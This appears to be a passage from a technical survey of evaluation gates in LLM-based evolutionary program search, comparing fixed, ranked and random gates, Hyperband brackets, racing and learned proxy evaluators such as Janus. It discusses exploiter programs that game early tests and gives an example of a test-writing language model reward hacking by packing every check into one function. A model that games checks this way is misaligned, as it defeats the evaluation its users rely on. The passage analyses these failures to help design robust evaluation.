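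The gate still passed 87 revisions that changed behaviour, and its usefulness depends on how common such revisions are. If only 5% of 1,000 revisions changed behaviour, the gate would reject about 30 of those 50 and 38 of the 950 harmless ones, so most of its rejections would be false. The revisions also didn't come from a search that had selected programs for passing these suites, and the 59.9% could fall after many generations of such selection.

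In an evolutionary program search, tests of this kind suit code whose behaviour should stay the same, such as the code that enforces a memory limit around an evolving function. They record what the current program does, so a gate based on them could reject the changes the search is looking for.

A language model that writes tests can also hack its reward. For example, it could meet a demand for fewer tests by packing every check into one test function. TeSearch therefore sets a minimum size based on the number of public functions and methods in the module.

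### Fixed, ranked and random gates

A threshold can be a fixed score or a rank, and the two fail differently when exploiters become more common. Suppose the exploiters in the first example increase from 50 to 500 while the good programs stay at ten.

A gate with a fixed threshold at the strict level passes all 500 exploiters, the usual six good programs and about ten poor ones. Evaluation then takes about 52,600 units instead of 8,500, but the good programs still reach full scoring. A gate that always passes the 75 candidates with the highest early scores keeps evaluation at 8,500 units, but exploiters fill all 75 places. Users can see the pass rate climb with the fixed gate but see nothing unusual with the ranked one.

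With a ranked gate, exploitability also depends on the order of the filters. If a check that catches 90% of exploiters runs before the ranking, only 50 of the 500 exploiters remain, which leaves 25 of the 75 places for other programs. If the same check runs after the ranking, it removes most of the 75 finalists, and no good programs remain.

Tying the threshold to the current leader has a related weakness, because valid candidates may never reach it if the leader got its early score by gaming the test. A fixed minimum avoids this problem but needs adjusting as the search improves.

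A random gate lets some rejected candidates through to full scoring. EvoAlloc, for example, fully scores 30% of its rejects, and those that do well can become parents. On circle packing, Dai and colleagues tried rates of 0, 10, 30, 50 and 70%. The final scores were similar, but the search took the fewest tokens to match ShinkaEvolve's final score when the rate was 30%.

Random promotion is an inefficient way to recover good programs. The strict gate in the first example rejects about 925 candidates, four of them good. Fully scoring a random 30% of the rejects takes about 27,800 units and recovers 1.2 good programs on average. This brings the total to 36,300 units for 7.2 good programs, whereas the loose gate passes nine for 25,700 units. Random promotion is still useful for detecting that the strict gate is rejecting good programs, which would be a reason to loosen it.

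Even for this purpose, a small sample provides little information when good programs are rare. If the search fully scores 5% of the rejects, it tests 46 candidates and has only a 19% chance of finding any of the four good ones. If it finds none, the true share of good programs among the rejects could still be about 6%, or nearly 60 programs. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps, because good rejects are more likely to be there. Each good reject found then counts as 1/π programs, where π was its chance of selection.

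EvoAlloc uses such results to change its gate during the search. In one run on exam questions, it evaluated broadly at first. After 19 full evaluations it favoured scaffolds with at least three correct answers out of eight, and after 31 it raised the threshold to four. If the eight questions are typical of the exam, a scaffold with a true accuracy of 40% has a 41% chance of getting at least four right. At 35% accuracy the chance is still 29%, so the stricter rule separates similar scaffolds poorly. EvoAlloc also uses the performance of a scaffold's relatives and how much of the program has changed.

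Before adopting a new rule, EvoAlloc compares it with the old one on only two candidates, chosen from those with known full scores for which the rules give different decisions. It picks the rule that misses fewer new best programs and breaks ties in favour of the one that needs fewer full evaluations. Two candidates can easily favour the wrong rule, but the random promotions give later revisions a chance to correct the mistake.

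### Successive halving and Hyperband

Research on hyperparameters, the settings of a machine learning algorithm such as its learning rate, offers a more systematic way to choose how strict early stages should be. It builds on successive halving, which *AdaEva* and EvalAlloc also use. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Hyperband* that the user must first choose the number of candidates, n, which share a total budget B, so each gets B/n on average. A larger n makes the search more likely to include a good candidate, but each candidate gets less testing before the first cut.

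The right test length depends on how quickly early scores approach final ones. Suppose two candidates have final scores of 0.80 and 0.74, and early scores can differ from final ones by up to 0.05. The better candidate's early score can then be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85 and the other's from 0.69 to 0.79, so the early ranking may be wrong. The ranking is certain to be right only if the maximum error is less than 0.03, half the gap between the final scores. Candidates therefore need longer tests when early scores are less reliable or final scores are closer together.

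Hyperband runs successive halving several times, each with a different balance between the number of candidates and the length of the first test, so it avoids choosing a single n. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes these runs, called brackets, as a hedge against not knowing how early and late performance are related. In its example, full scoring takes 81 units and each round keeps about a third of the candidates. The formulas produce the following schedule.

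| Bracket | Candidates and units for each, round by round |
|---|---|
| 4 | 81 at 1 unit, 27 at 3, 9 at 9, 3 at 27, 1 at 81 |
| 3 | 34 at 3 units, 11 at 9, 3 at 27, 1 at 81 |
| 2 | 15 at 9 units, 5 at 27, 1 at 81 |
| 1 | 8 at 27 units, 2 at 81 |
| 0 | 5 at 81 units |

If every round starts its tests afresh, the whole schedule uses 1,902 units for 143 candidates, while fully scoring all of them would take 11,583. A candidate that starts slowly but finishes well will probably fail the first cut in bracket 4, but in bracket 0 it would be fully scored immediately. *DEHB* (2021) notes that hedging across brackets in this way guarantees Hyperband will be at most a constant factor slower than random search, which here means fully scoring randomly chosen settings.

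The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to evolutionary program search, because the theory in the Hyperband paper assumes that new candidates always come from the same distribution, whereas an evolving archive changes what the model proposes. Candidates also become more alike as a search converges, so a short test that ranked the first generation well may be too short to rank the fiftieth. Gates that tighten over time, like EvoAlloc's, therefore call for caution.

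Exploiters are a more serious problem because their early scores may not approach the final score. A program can score perfectly in every short round and fail only in full scoring. If 5% of candidates are such exploiters, bracket 4 has a 98% chance of containing at least one, and an exploiter then takes the single place in the last round. Full scoring may catch it, but by then the bracket has dropped every good candidate. Bracket 0 makes no early cuts, and its five candidates have a 77% chance of including no exploiters.

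A program search can use this idea by sending a few new candidates straight to full scoring. This gives the user a sample of all candidates rather than only rejects, so the user can also check how well the early scores predict the full ones.

*AdaEva* uses Kendall's W to measure whether rankings on one test instance carry over to others. W is 1 if all instances rank the candidates in the same order and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated. In starting populations, it was 1.00 for bin packing, 0.61 for factory scheduling, 0.66 for BBOB and 0.03 for delivery routing.

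A low value doesn't always rule out a short test. The routing programs were so similar in quality that choosing the wrong one made almost no difference, and one framework progressed quickly with a single instance. On BBOB, the programs differed a lot in quality, and testing on a single instance worked badly. The user needs to know both how often a short test ranks programs wrongly and how much quality is lost when it does.

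*AdaEva*'s racing method adapts the number of instances to these differences. In bin packing, it stopped evaluating 93% of candidates after the first five instances and used seven on average. In factory scheduling, it stopped only 46% that early and used 19 on average. But as in CacheCraft, extra instances can't expose an exploit that works on all of them.

### Cheap evaluators that learn from full scores

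A quick test can also improve during the search. Janus is for problems where full scoring requires a long simulation or a physical experiment. It has a language model write small programs, called proxies, that predict the result, and then uses them as an early stage. A proxy for battery charging, for example, estimates temperature and wear from the proposed charging plan.

1. The language model writes new candidates, and several proxies predict each one's quality and its chance of being valid.
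2. Janus picks candidates for full scoring by the sum

   wq·p·s + wu·p·σ + wn·η

   where p is the predicted chance that the candidate is valid, s its predicted quality, σ the uncertainty of the prediction, and η a measure of how different it is from earlier programs. The three w values are weights.
3. Full scoring replaces the prediction. Only candidates that it finds valid can enter the archive or become the current best.
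4. The new results change how much Janus relies on each proxy. After every batch, it refits the proxies and rescores the waiting candidates. The language model also writes new proxies, and Janus favours those that identify the best of the fully scored programs.

The uncertainty term sends some candidates to full scoring because their scores can't be predicted reliably by the proxies. The results reveal the proxies' errors, so a program can't benefit for long from a prediction that is far too high. Predictions that are too low are harder to correct, because the candidate may never reach full scoring. Janus therefore regularly sends new candidates to full scoring regardless of their predicted scores.

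Liu and colleagues compared Janus with the same kind of search without proxies on five simulated design problems, with three runs each. They counted the full evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the search without proxies finally achieved.

| Problem | Without proxies | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Optical chip layout | 48 | 40 |
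| Chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Perishable stock | 29 | 5 |

The number of evaluations falls by an average of 59.1% across the five problems. Two of the largest reductions are on problems that needed few evaluations anyway, but the total still falls by 55%, from 396 to 180. Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many LLM tokens per full evaluation, which is worthwhile when an evaluation takes hours but perhaps not when it takes seconds.

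Liu and colleagues tested removing parts of the system on two problems. Stopping the evolution of new proxies lowered the final improvement by 13% for network queues and 34% for the chip layout. These results support changing the proxies during the search, although three runs are too few to rule out chance. No experiment removed only the refitting or only the candidates that skip the proxies, so the value of each of these safeguards is unknown.

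Refitting the proxies helps only if the full scores are right. If a program exploits a flaw in the simulation itself, Janus records a high score and adjusts the proxies to match that score. The early stage then sends more programs of the same kind to full scoring.
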